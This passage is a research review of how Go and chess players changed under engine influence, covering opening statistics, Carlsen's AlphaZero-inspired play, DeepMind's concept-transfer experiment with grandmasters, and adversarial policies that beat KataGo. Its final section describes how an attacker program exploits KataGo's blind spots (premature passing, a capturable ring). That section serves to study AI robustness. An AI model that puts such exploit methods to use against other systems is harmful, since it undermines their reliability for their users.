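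Concentration on a few patterns increased most among the strongest players. The ten most popular patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of those started by the top tenth of professionals that year and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. In 2003 the same ten made up only 4.02% and 2.48%. Comparing the two years this way exaggerates the change, because the researchers picked the ten for their popularity in 2021. The share of each year's four most popular patterns, which rose from about a tenth to over a third, is a fairer measure.

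This is compatible with the finding that games became more novel, because novelty is measured against everything in the archive and concentration against other games of the same year. If most professionals switch to the same few new corner patterns, their openings can differ from past ones and still resemble one another. The measures also cover different parts of the board. Two games can share a corner pattern but differ in their overall sequence of moves, because the players started in another corner or interrupted the pattern to play elsewhere.

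The effect of engines looks smaller over a longer period. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on creative work by people and machines, cites Bret Beheim's 2025 study of Go openings over some four centuries. Beheim found that engines disrupted openings modestly and briefly, and that openings were already becoming less diverse before engines arrived. Beheim's results may differ from those of Choi and colleagues because a few fashionable corner patterns can become dominant without much change in the rest of the opening. Choi and colleagues' data also end in 2021, too early to show whether players later returned to more varied openings.

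For professionals, a narrower choice of openings may simply shift the contest to later in the game. Choi and colleagues found that after engines appeared, players spent less time on standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they cannot prepare at home.

### More entangled games

Professionals now play the middle game differently, though not clearly better. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fights in a position depend on one another, using professional games from 1980 to 2026.

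The researchers had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point on the board. They treated every connected group of stones and every disputed empty area as a separate unit. Then they added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's estimates changed, and repeated this many times. Two units received a strong link if their estimates tended to change together, whether in favour of the same player or opposite ones, and distance weakened the link. They calculated the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many units are strongly linked, and called it tension. When tension is high, a player can rarely settle one fight without affecting others.

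Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It then settled above its level before AlphaGo, close to that of Leela Zero's games. High tension is not in itself a sign of skill, since random moves produce even more of it for most of the game. Beginners' games also have more tension than masters' because beginners leave weak groups all over the board.

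The timing suggests that engines did not cause the whole rise in unresolved fights. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began soon after early milestones in Go programming, including a version of Crazy Stone from around 2006. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no sign that players learned from Crazy Stone even in 2015. Professionals had probably started to leave more fights unresolved for other reasons, and engines then led them to do so more often.

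Professionals still make more mistakes as these fights accumulate. In evenly balanced positions, their error rate rises steadily into the late middle game, while the rate for engines seems to stay low. This may help explain why the 2021 study found no improvement after each player's fiftieth move. Players may have become better at handling complicated positions but also entered more of them, leaving the average quality of their moves unchanged.

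### Better moves without reasons

Professionals say that they do not understand all of the engines' moves. In the article that towforce posted, a leading woman player said of the engine, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension." According to the article, Shin Jin-seo cannot explain every move either, although he has studied with engines since 2017.

Choi and colleagues think that the best players adopted the new corner patterns most readily because they could work out the reasons behind them and find the right continuations. But adoption alone is weak evidence of understanding, because top professionals also have the most to gain from preparation and face opponents who will punish an outdated pattern. In the other study by Choi and colleagues, weaker professionals closed slightly more of the gap to the engine, which would be surprising if learning depended mainly on understanding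 the engine's ideas deeply.

Players can learn from an engine without knowing why its moves are good. A professional who guesses thousands of moves and checks each one against KataGo will gradually come to prefer the shapes that KataGo rates highly. He may then find good moves in positions he has never seen without being able to explain why they work. If understanding an idea means using it correctly in new positions, he has understood some of KataGo's play, but he would have trouble teaching it to anyone else.

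## Chess players after four decades of engines

Chess players had decades to get used to engines, whereas Go professionals went from having no useful engine to having a superhuman one within about a year. The first home chess computer went on sale in 1977 and played like an amateur, and the best engines on sale did not catch up with the best players until the early 2000s. Chess therefore provides better evidence than Go on whether people learn from engines that are not yet superhuman, and on whether a new kind of engine helps players who already own a superhuman one.

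### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

After 1977, chess computers spread quickly in Western Europe. Soviet players could hardly get one until 1989, because Soviet factories made no competitive model and a Western embargo kept microchips out. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference as a natural experiment. It followed about 20,000 tournament players through more than 500,000 games from 1970 to 2000, comparing changes in Western and Soviet players' results after adjusting for age and lasting differences in strength between players. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977 and lost that lead once Soviet players could buy computers too.

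The two groups' ratings followed similar trends before 1977. Western players then moved ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989. On average, access to chess computers added about 11 Elo points to a player's rating. Under the Elo formula, a player who gains 11 points is expected to score 51.6% against a previously equal opponent.

This figure probably understates what a player gained by training with a computer. Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not who owned a machine. If only half of the Western players used one, and the others gained nothing, the users gained 22 points each. Ratings also hardly change if all Western players improve equally and mostly play one another. Games between the two regions avoid this problem, and in those games access to a computer raised a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. That equals a gain of about 21 Elo points even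 if all the extra wins would otherwise have been draws.

The evidence from the moves is weaker. Gaessler and Piezunka had Stockfish evaluate 21 million moves and found that Western players' moves were slightly more accurate after 1977, but the change was small enough to be chance. The improvement was clearer when they played White. That fits the explanation that training against machines helped, because early machines always opened the same way with White, so people mostly trained by playing White against them. But the difference between the two colours could also be chance. The years after 1989 are also hard to interpret, because the end of the Soviet Union changed much more in its players' lives than the supply of electronics.

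### Who gained, and what the machines did not teach

Players gained mainly when the best machine on sale was stronger than they were, so amateurs could benefit in the early 1980s, while grandmasters had to wait for stronger machines. This comparison between weaker and stronger players is more convincing than the one between regions, because it also holds among players in the same region and year, who lived through the same political changes. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a machine is a useful opponent when it makes replies the player could not have anticipated.

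Players with few people to train with also gained more. The benefit of access to chess computers was about a quarter smaller for each standard deviation increase in a country's number of chess events per player. Players with a stronger machine available entered fewer tournaments, presumably because they could practise at home. Between 1980 and 1988, the spread of ratings grew about half as much in Western Europe as in the Soviet Union, as one would expect if the computers mostly helped weaker players catch up.

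However, players with access to computers were slightly worse at punishing mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth by value lost. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access and by just under 30 for those with it. The researchers attribute this to the machines' consistency, since a tired human partner sometimes loses a piece by mistake, which gives the other player practice in noticing errors. The effect is small, and players with access still won more games overall, but the difference suggests that people learned to play against the kind of opponent they trained with.

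### The best players from 1985 to 2021

Few of the players in that study were near the top of the game. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) examined the 20 highest-rated players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. It used Stockfish 16 to judge more than 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents, leaving out fast games, the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60.

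Their main measure was accuracy, a score out of 100 based on how far a player's moves fall short of the engine's. They preferred it to a plain count of hundredths of a pawn lost because losing the equivalent of two pawns is disastrous in a level position but makes no difference in one already won. They also calculated match rates and counted errors of different sizes.

The best players' accuracy was flat until the mid-1990s, rose slowly until the early 2010s, and then levelled off. Bilalić and colleagues tested for sudden jumps and found none. The accuracy of players under 20 did jump in about 1999, when they had strong engines on home computers and could find games and opponents on the internet. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose by only about 2% for the top 20. An earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues had found a rise of more than 8%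 for world champions and their opponents, but a study of champions depends heavily on who held the title.

Over the whole period, the best players' accuracy rose along with the rating of the best engine they could buy, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that mostly rise for 37 years will be strongly correlated. The players in the top 20 also changed from year to year. The internet could have brought talented children from more countries into the game, which would raise the standard of the best juniors even if nobody learned from an engine.

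The researchers had expected a second improvement in the late 2010s, after AlphaZero and the free neural-network engines that followed. An earlier conference abstract, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, had reported one based on 2.8 million moves. The larger paper repeats the claim in its introduction, but its results do not support it. The top players and juniors did not improve after 2017, and both groups got noticeably worse in 2020 and 2021. Players over 65 did improve, but they began improving in the mid-2010s, before the new engines were available.

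Bilalić and colleagues point out that chess engines were already about 200 Elo points above the best players before AlphaZero, so the new engines improved on help that was already superhuman. Go professionals had never had such help before. Using Stockfish 16 to evaluate play also makes the result more credible, because Stockfish has included a neural network since 2020 and should have given players better scores if they had learned to play more like the new engines.

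Players may still have learned something. The data end in 2021, so they cover only about three years of play with the new engines, and the pandemic disrupted two of those years. The study also excludes the first ten moves, so it would miss any improvement there, and the Go professionals had made their largest gains in the opening.

### What Carlsen said and what he played

The best-known evidence for AlphaZero's influence is a remark by Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, at the Norway Chess tournament in June 2019. Doggers (2019) reports in *Carlsen Wins 2019 Norway Chess With Round To Spare* that Carlsen said he had become "a very different player in terms of style" and had been influenced by his heroes, naming AlphaZero and Daniil Dubov. Dubov, a grandmaster, had helped him prepare for the 2018 world championship and had many ideas for sacrifices in the opening. Bilalić and colleagues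 open their paper with a version of the remark that omits Dubov. Carlsen also said that he was using ideas from his championship preparation in almost every game and that his poor results in 2017 and 2018 had motivated him.

Peter Heine Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts, gives examples of the new style in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019). In a game from the same tournament, Carlsen let Shakhriyar Mamedyarov take a pawn and advanced his own rook's pawn to h4, h5 and h6. This shut Black's bishop in the corner beside its king, much as AlphaZero had cramped Stockfish. Nielsen judged Black to be strategically lost, despite being a pawn up and facing no immediate threat, but Mamedyarov drew. In two other games that year, Carlsen castled on the side where his king had less shelter but more squares to move to, which *Game Changer* had said AlphaZero valued.

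The game against Mamedyarov is fairly good evidence that Carlsen understood the idea well enough to use it in a new position. AlphaZero had advanced the pawn in the same opening after an exchange of queens, while Carlsen advanced it with queens still on the board. He may have worked out the moves at home with an engine, though, and he had played the same first nine moves against another opponent earlier in the tournament.

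Nielsen also makes a rare attempt to predict what AlphaZero would play. Two months earlier, Mamedyarov could have pushed his rook's pawn to h3 against Carlsen but did not. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have pushed it, but nobody seems to have run AlphaZero on the position.

Carlsen's accuracy did not rise when his style changed. Bilalić and colleagues found that his play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but fell short of his peak in 2012 and 2013. Carlsen gave a roughly similar account in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Magnus Carlsen*, where he named 2013–14 and 2019 as his two peaks and said he had been a very different player in each. Accuracy may miss part of what he gained, because it measures how well he solved the problems he faced, not how difficult he made the game for his opponents.

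### Counts of openings

A few games chosen by a member of Carlsen's team cannot show that grandmasters in general took up AlphaZero's ideas. A count of how often they advanced the rook's pawn before and after 2017 would be better evidence. Game databases contain the data needed to make such a count, but one is hard to find. Players disagree about how new the advance is. In the Chess.com discussion *Have lines including h4 been on the rise since AlphaZero*, one contributor objects that advancing the h-pawn has always been part of chess strategy. Another replies that in some openings, such as the one Carlsen played against Mamedyarov, experts would have frowned on it 20 years earlier.

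Even if a count showed a rise, AlphaZero would be only one possible cause. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) studied how move choices spread between players and found signs that players do not simply choose moves in proportion to how often others play them. If Carlsen wins with an early h4, others may copy him without having looked at any of AlphaZero's games. Openings also changed greatly before computers existed. *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026* (Olson, 2026) reports that Black answered 1.d4 with 1...Nf6 in under 3% of games in the 1900s and in more than half by the 1920s, after a new school of players argued for attacking the centre with pieces from a distance.

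*How data analysis has changed the NBA and top-level chess* (Lorenz, 2024) counts all the openings, classified by their standard codes, in games between players of top-100 strength and compares 1990 with 2019.

| | 1990 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening codes needed to cover half of all games | 57 | under 30 |
| Share of games drawn | about 57% | almost 65% |

None of the ten most common openings of 1990 was still in the top ten in 2019. Risky defences such as the King's Indian had given way to solid ones such as the Berlin, the opposite of what someone who knew only AlphaZero's published sacrifices might have expected. Most of those 29 years came before AlphaZero, so the comparison provides little evidence for or against its influence. The shift better fits the effect of engines in general. When everyone can check an opening with the same programs, players drop the lines that the programs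 rate as slightly worse.

### When the opponent leaves the preparation

Grandmasters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine, according to TechSpot. If an opponent has three sensible replies on each of ten moves, the game can go 59,049 ways. That is too many to memorise, so players learn the main lines and leave out replies that the engine rates as weak. Those replies can still work against a player who cannot find the moves that punish them.

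Players can memorise an opening move without learning why it works, as an old example from the Ruy Lopez shows. White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5, and Black plays 3...a6, attacking the bishop. If White takes the knight and then the pawn, Black wins the pawn back by moving his queen to d4, where it attacks both White's knight and the pawn on e4. Someone who has memorised 3...a6 but doesn't know the queen move will be a pawn down as soon as an opponent makes those two captures.

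A few moves later in the main line, White defends the e4 pawn with a rook. The queen move no longer wins anything back, so White now really threatens Black's pawn and Black has to respond, usually by driving the bishop away with 6...b5. A player who knows the moves but not why 3...a6 works will miss this change, because the position looks much the same as before.

The reason for 3...a6 takes one sentence to explain, but an engine's pawn sacrifice may depend on pressure lasting 20 moves. A player who cannot find the moves to keep it up has lost a pawn for nothing, even if the engine rates the line as equal.

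Carlsen used an idea of AlphaZero's against Wesley So in 2019, offering a pawn with 10...f4 where players had usually moved a knight. AlphaZero had found the move in a training game from an assigned position, and Nielsen thinks it played the sacrifice only because that was the best option in a position it rated poorly. In the analysis in *Game Changer*, White takes the pawn, but So declined it. Nielsen admits that the moves that followed were inaccurate. Carlsen still got good play for his pieces and took a draw, which counted as a win for Black in that tie-break game. White had ten minutes and Black seven, so the errors may have come from haste as much as from any gap in understanding.

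Carlsen did better against Maxim Matlakov later that year, when he followed AlphaZero in giving up a pawn for lasting pressure. Matlakov departed from AlphaZero's game on move 11. Nielsen still ranks the Matlakov game among Carlsen's strategic successes.

These examples are too few to show how often grandmasters understand what they have memorised. Accuracy scores cannot show this either, because Bilalić and colleagues start counting at move 11, when many players are still following their preparation. Clock times would help to distinguish memorised moves from those worked out during the game, since players usually make memorised moves within seconds. A researcher could compare the moves a player makes just after his first long think with his moves in equally difficult positions from openings he has not prepared. If he understands the ideas behind his preparation, he should play better in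 the positions it leads to.

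## 2023 to 2025: teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Grandmasters prepare with engines, so an engine-like move in a tournament game may come from memory. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network, showed examples to four leading grandmasters, then asked them to find AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, first described the experiment in the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

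McGrath and colleagues had searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already had. The new study searched for concepts that players lacked, so it could not start from a list of known ones. It looked for cases where AlphaZero clearly preferred one plan to another, and tried to identify what in the network corresponded to that preference.

### A concept as a direction

When AlphaZero's search rates one line (a sequence of moves and replies) clearly higher than another, the positions in the better line probably have some feature that those in the worse line lack, such as more active pieces.

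The researchers worked with two of the network's late layers, 19 and 23, each of which outputs a list *z* of 16,384 numbers for a position. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights *v*, one for each number. As with the earlier probes, the weighted sum *v*·*z* scores how strongly the concept is present in the position. Geometrically, *v* is a direction, and the score measures how far the position lies along it. The researchers accept that this method will miss any concept the network stores in a more complicated form.

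They then looked for weights that score the better line at least as high as the worse one at every step:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

such that *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

The plus sign marks the better line and the minus sign the worse one. Minimising the sum tends to set most weights to exactly zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. The problem is convex, so a solution that beats all those close to it is also the best overall.

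In this invented example, a layer outputs only three numbers per position, and the two lines are three steps long. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the example also requires the better line to lead by at least 1.

| Step | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |
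| 3 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |

For the first two steps, the smallest weights that work are (0.5, 0, 0). The better line scores 1.5 to the other line's 0.5 at step 1, and 2 to 1 at step 2. At step 3 both lines score 1, so these weights fail. The smallest weights that satisfy all three steps are (0.75, 0.5, 0). With these, the better line leads by 1.5 at step 1 and by 1 at steps 2 and 3.

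With 16,384 numbers and only a short line, many sets of weights would fit. To narrow the choice, the researchers also compared the better line with worse ones that branch off from it after one move, two moves and so on. Each comparison adds inequalities.

AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. In that case, the better line should contain less of the concept, so the researchers reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them could be arbitrary.

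Once the researchers had a concept, they searched for other positions in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one at every step. Each of these positions became a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. Some positions could meet this test by chance. Random weights would satisfy ten independent inequalities about once in a thousand tries, and the true rate is probably higher because successive positions in a line are similar. The researchers therefore needed other evidence that the puzzles for a concept had something in common.

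### Teaching a weaker program first

If a concept is real, a player who studies some of its puzzles should get better at the rest. The researchers tested this on a program before testing it on people. For each concept, they chose a student from the versions of AlphaZero saved during training. It was the latest version whose top move matched the final program's in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, so it could play chess but had learned little of the concept.

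The student then trained on some of the puzzles to reduce

loss = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a move, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all moves and training puzzles. The loss is zero when the two give every move the same probability. Afterwards the researchers counted how often student and teacher had the same favourite move in puzzles held back from training.

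A weak program will learn something from any training on a strong program's play, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The students trained on a concept's puzzles learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, they played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

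The students trained on concept puzzles also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. The puzzles evidently improved their chess in general, so a student's progress on a concept may not have come entirely from learning that concept.

Schut and colleagues report that selecting students by the 20% rule eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

### Comparing concepts with human games

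The researchers tried two ways of finding concepts that were new to people. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because anything the stronger version had learned since the weaker one was likely to be advanced. They then compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters.

The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and human games through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the outputs covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions in AlphaZero's games were slightly less varied, so variety of positions does not explain the difference.

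To test a single concept, the researchers tried to rebuild its weights *v* from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

Each error is the squared distance between *v* and the closest combination of the chosen directions. Suppose *v* is (1, 1), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). The error is 1 using the human direction and 0.04 using AlphaZero's, so the novelty is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive however many directions they used. This eliminated another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every thousand candidates after both filters.

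A high novelty score means that AlphaZero's responses to human games do not capture the concept well. A grandmaster may still know the concept but seldom get a chance to use it, or may consider it in most games and reject it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any new concept will resemble known ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term pressure, and that the novelty may lie in using known ideas in positions where people would not think of them.

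### The experiment with the grandmasters

The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik; Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the world championship in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world blitz champion. Kramnik had already worked with McGrath and colleagues on the earlier AlphaZero study. The published scores are anonymous.

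The researchers assigned each grandmaster three or four concepts that none of the others had, with four puzzles for each concept. In the first phase, the grandmasters gave the move they would play and explained their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's main line and some alternatives, but no explanation in words. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to.

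The middle phase resembles John Roycroft's 1980s study of an endgame database's moves, except that the researchers had grouped the examples by concept.

| Grandmaster | First test | Second test | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

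The changes and totals in the table are calculated from the published scores. The paper reports a 6% gain for the fourth grandmaster, apparently calculated as if each test had 16 puzzles.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is correct, but the standard error is too small. It would be about 0.32 even if the eight gains were as equal as the reported counts allow. With a standard error of 0.32, a gain this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty, so the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than reported.

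### How often they found the moves unaided

The first test is useful on its own because it measures how often some of the world's best players find such moves without help. They found a quarter of the moves, with no opponent or tournament clock. The researchers expected them to analyse each position in depth, so haste probably doesn't explain the moves they missed.

The figure is weak evidence of how often grandmasters would match AlphaZero's moves in general. Even amateurs on Lichess matched Stockfish more often than that in ordinary positions. The grandmasters scored lower because the researchers had looked for positions whose solutions people would miss. If the puzzles came from the positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, the network of a version only 75 points weaker would also have missed the solutions, at least without search.

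The researchers also asked the grandmasters what they would play, not what they expected AlphaZero to play. In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue with a rook capture (Rxh5), but AlphaZero brings the queen back to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. According to the researchers, no other plan keeps White's advantage. A grandmaster who knew AlphaZero's games might have guessed that it would play this way without trusting himself to do the same.

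### Other explanations for the improvement

The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle. The grandmasters could also have learned from the answers that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles. They had missed three in four in the first phase, presumably most often by choosing a natural move.

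Grandmasters might have scored considerably higher just by learning that the obvious move was often wrong. Suppose AlphaZero's move is a grandmaster's first choice in 25% of the puzzles and his second choice in 35%. He would gain 10 percentage points by always giving his second choice, without learning any concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, but argue that players at this level already do so routinely, so priming should affect them less than it would weaker players. That is reasonable, but such players don't normally assume that the obvious move is wrong, and doing so in a real game would be a mistake.

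The researchers had dealt with this problem when they taught the student programs, by training some of them on random positions. They could have done something similar with the grandmasters by having half of them study AlphaZero's answers to puzzles for unrelated concepts. That half would have had the same practice and the same hint about natural moves. If the others still improved more, the concepts themselves would be the most likely reason.

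Differences in puzzle difficulty are another possible cause. Suppose a concept has eight puzzles and a grandmaster can solve only three of them. If the researchers divide the puzzles at random into two sets of four, all three solvable ones will land in the same set one time in seven, and the grandmaster will seem to have improved or worsened by three puzzles. These chance differences should largely cancel out over 13 concepts, but they make the result for any one concept nearly worthless.

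They also make it risky to compare the grandmasters with one another. The first improved most, but a score of zero can only stay level or rise, and is probably partly bad luck. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the first may also have had easier ones to learn. The researchers chose this design because they could not know in advance which concepts people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible. They describe the study as a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

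The filters also limit what we can infer from the result about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had been able to learn, which ruled out nearly all the candidates. But passing this test did not guarantee that people could learn a concept, because a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers may pick up a pattern that no human can see.

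### AlphaZero as the examiner

A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster's answer matched AlphaZero's, so the scores, like match rates, count a different but equally good move as a miss. Excluding pairs of lines with similar values made this less likely, because AlphaZero rated the rejected line clearly worse, but the grandmaster may have had a third move in mind.

Schut and colleagues also point out that people, unlike AlphaZero, play against opponents who get tired, run short of time and have weaknesses, so a grandmaster may have good reason to choose a different move. It would help to have another strong engine measure how much worse each answer was than the best move. If the grandmasters' wrong answers were closer to the best move in strength in the second test than in the first, their chess had improved as well as their agreement with AlphaZero.

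### One missed bishop move

In one puzzle, White can develop a bishop on move 9. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first. Black drives it away with a pawn move to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. White seems to have gained nothing and given Black a free pawn move.

The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king. Four moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. By the usual count White loses 9 points and gains 7, with no immediate checkmate. White still stands better at the end of the line, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

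Every strong player knows that provoking a weakness can be useful, so *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* doubts that the grandmasters lacked any concept here. It suggests that players often know the idea and notice it in the position, but reject the move because they overlook something later in the line. On this view, AlphaZero found the bishop move because it calculates better.

The objection is a good one, but concepts and calculation are hard to separate. Nobody can calculate every line, and players use concepts largely to choose which lines to calculate. A grandmaster who has seen AlphaZero sacrifice its queen for lasting pressure may look one move further when a similar line comes up. If the grandmasters had merely been unable to calculate far enough, seeing the answers to other puzzles should not have helped them much.

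An experimenter could partly separate failures of calculation from misjudgments of the sacrifice by showing players the position after it and asking who stands better. Players who answer correctly but missed the bishop move probably didn't calculate that far, while those who think White is simply losing have misjudged what the sacrifice is worth.

### Understanding and rationalisation

A rationalisation is a reason that someone gives for a move because they already believe it is good. The reason may be fluent and even true, but it did not lead them to the move and would not help them find the next one. In 1997 Kasparov worked out an intelligent reason for a strange rook move by Deep Blue, but its designers said a bug had caused the move. Experts who explain an engine's good moves may be doing the same thing without anyone noticing.

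This suspicion applies to the grandmasters' remarks about AlphaZero's solutions. They knew the moves came from a superhuman engine when they called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one solution "something new". An experimenter could test this by telling grandmasters that AlphaZero had chosen some moves it actually rejected, and seeing whether they praised those too.

One comment was more informative because it made claims about particular pieces, which others can check. In another puzzle for the concept behind the bishop move, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. The grandmaster who had missed this move explained that the queen stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects the pawn on f4 and supports a later pawn push to b4. He called the push "not natural", since it gives up a pawn and opens lines near White's king. One check would be to try the queen move in a similar position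 where another piece already protects the f-pawn. If the queen belongs on d2 partly because it protects that pawn, the move should lose some of its value there.

That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first test and two of the four in the second. Two puzzles are very little evidence, but commentary could not have provided it, because in the second test he had to choose a move himself before anyone told him the right one. The preprint also describes a strict marking rule, under which the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This guards against lucky guesses, but it relies on fair markers, who should not know which test an answer came from.

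Success on new positions leaves some doubt about what the grandmasters had learned. AlphaZero's concept worked in every puzzle in the second test. The test had no similar-looking positions where a quiet regrouping or a queen sacrifice fails, so a player who had learned to play such moves too often would still have done well.

### What was missing from the lesson

Schut and colleagues could not confidently describe the concepts in words. They describe the one behind the bishop and queen moves as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces and hold back the opponent's plans, which would fit much of good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. When they mapped the concept's connections with concepts that people had already named, the strongest clues were links with White's space and with recapturing pieces,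 which would give a coach little to build a lesson on.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason why such concepts are hard to describe. The researchers studied a different network, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If AlphaZero works the same way, human concepts are least able to describe its late layers, which is where the grandmasters' puzzles came from. But low accuracy does not prove that human concepts are missing from those layers.

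The lesson also didn't let the grandmasters play their own move and see how AlphaZero would reply; they could only see its line. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this, along with more time, so that players can learn why AlphaZero did not choose their move. The history of Go supports the suggestion, since professionals improved mainly after they could test their own ideas on an engine.

Other researchers cannot repeat the whole experiment, because AlphaZero's code and games belong to DeepMind and the grandmasters' individual answers are private. But the team published all the puzzles it used, so anyone who can recruit a few grandmasters could give them both tests without the lesson in between. If their scores also rose from a quarter right to nearly half, the improvement would not be due to AlphaZero's concepts.

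## 2022 to 2026: studying a Go engine in order to beat it

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles were trying to find the moves it would play. A player who only wants to beat an engine may need to know only some of its faults or habits. The two best-documented cases involve the Go engine KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur, won games against it without a handicap by using a fault that another program had found. Shin Jin-seo won his match in July 2026, helped by two handicap stones and months of practice against KataGo.

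### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker had the same basic design as KataGo, but it learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of from self-play. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it took the reply from KataGo's policy network. The researchers only needed to run that network on positions of their choice, which anyone who downloads KataGo can do.

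The attacker could therefore predict KataGo's moves without being nearly as good a player. Yudkowsky's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns what a player can predict by thinking alone. The predictions were imperfect because KataGo searches before it moves, and the attacker's model of KataGo did not include that search.

Go players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The first attacker won by getting KataGo, playing without any search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules that computers use. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker, which had to win some other way.

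The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one pass through the search tree. KataGo is far stronger than any human at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Yet the attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. No single Elo rating can describe a program that loses to novices but beats an engine no professional can match. Anyone who predicted its games against KataGo from its results against people would have been almost certain that KataGo would win.

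### A ring of stones

The second attacker wins by capturing one very large group. It starts with a small group of its own that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring, and the attacker slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside, but it treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere.

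In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started to enclose the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. In such games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

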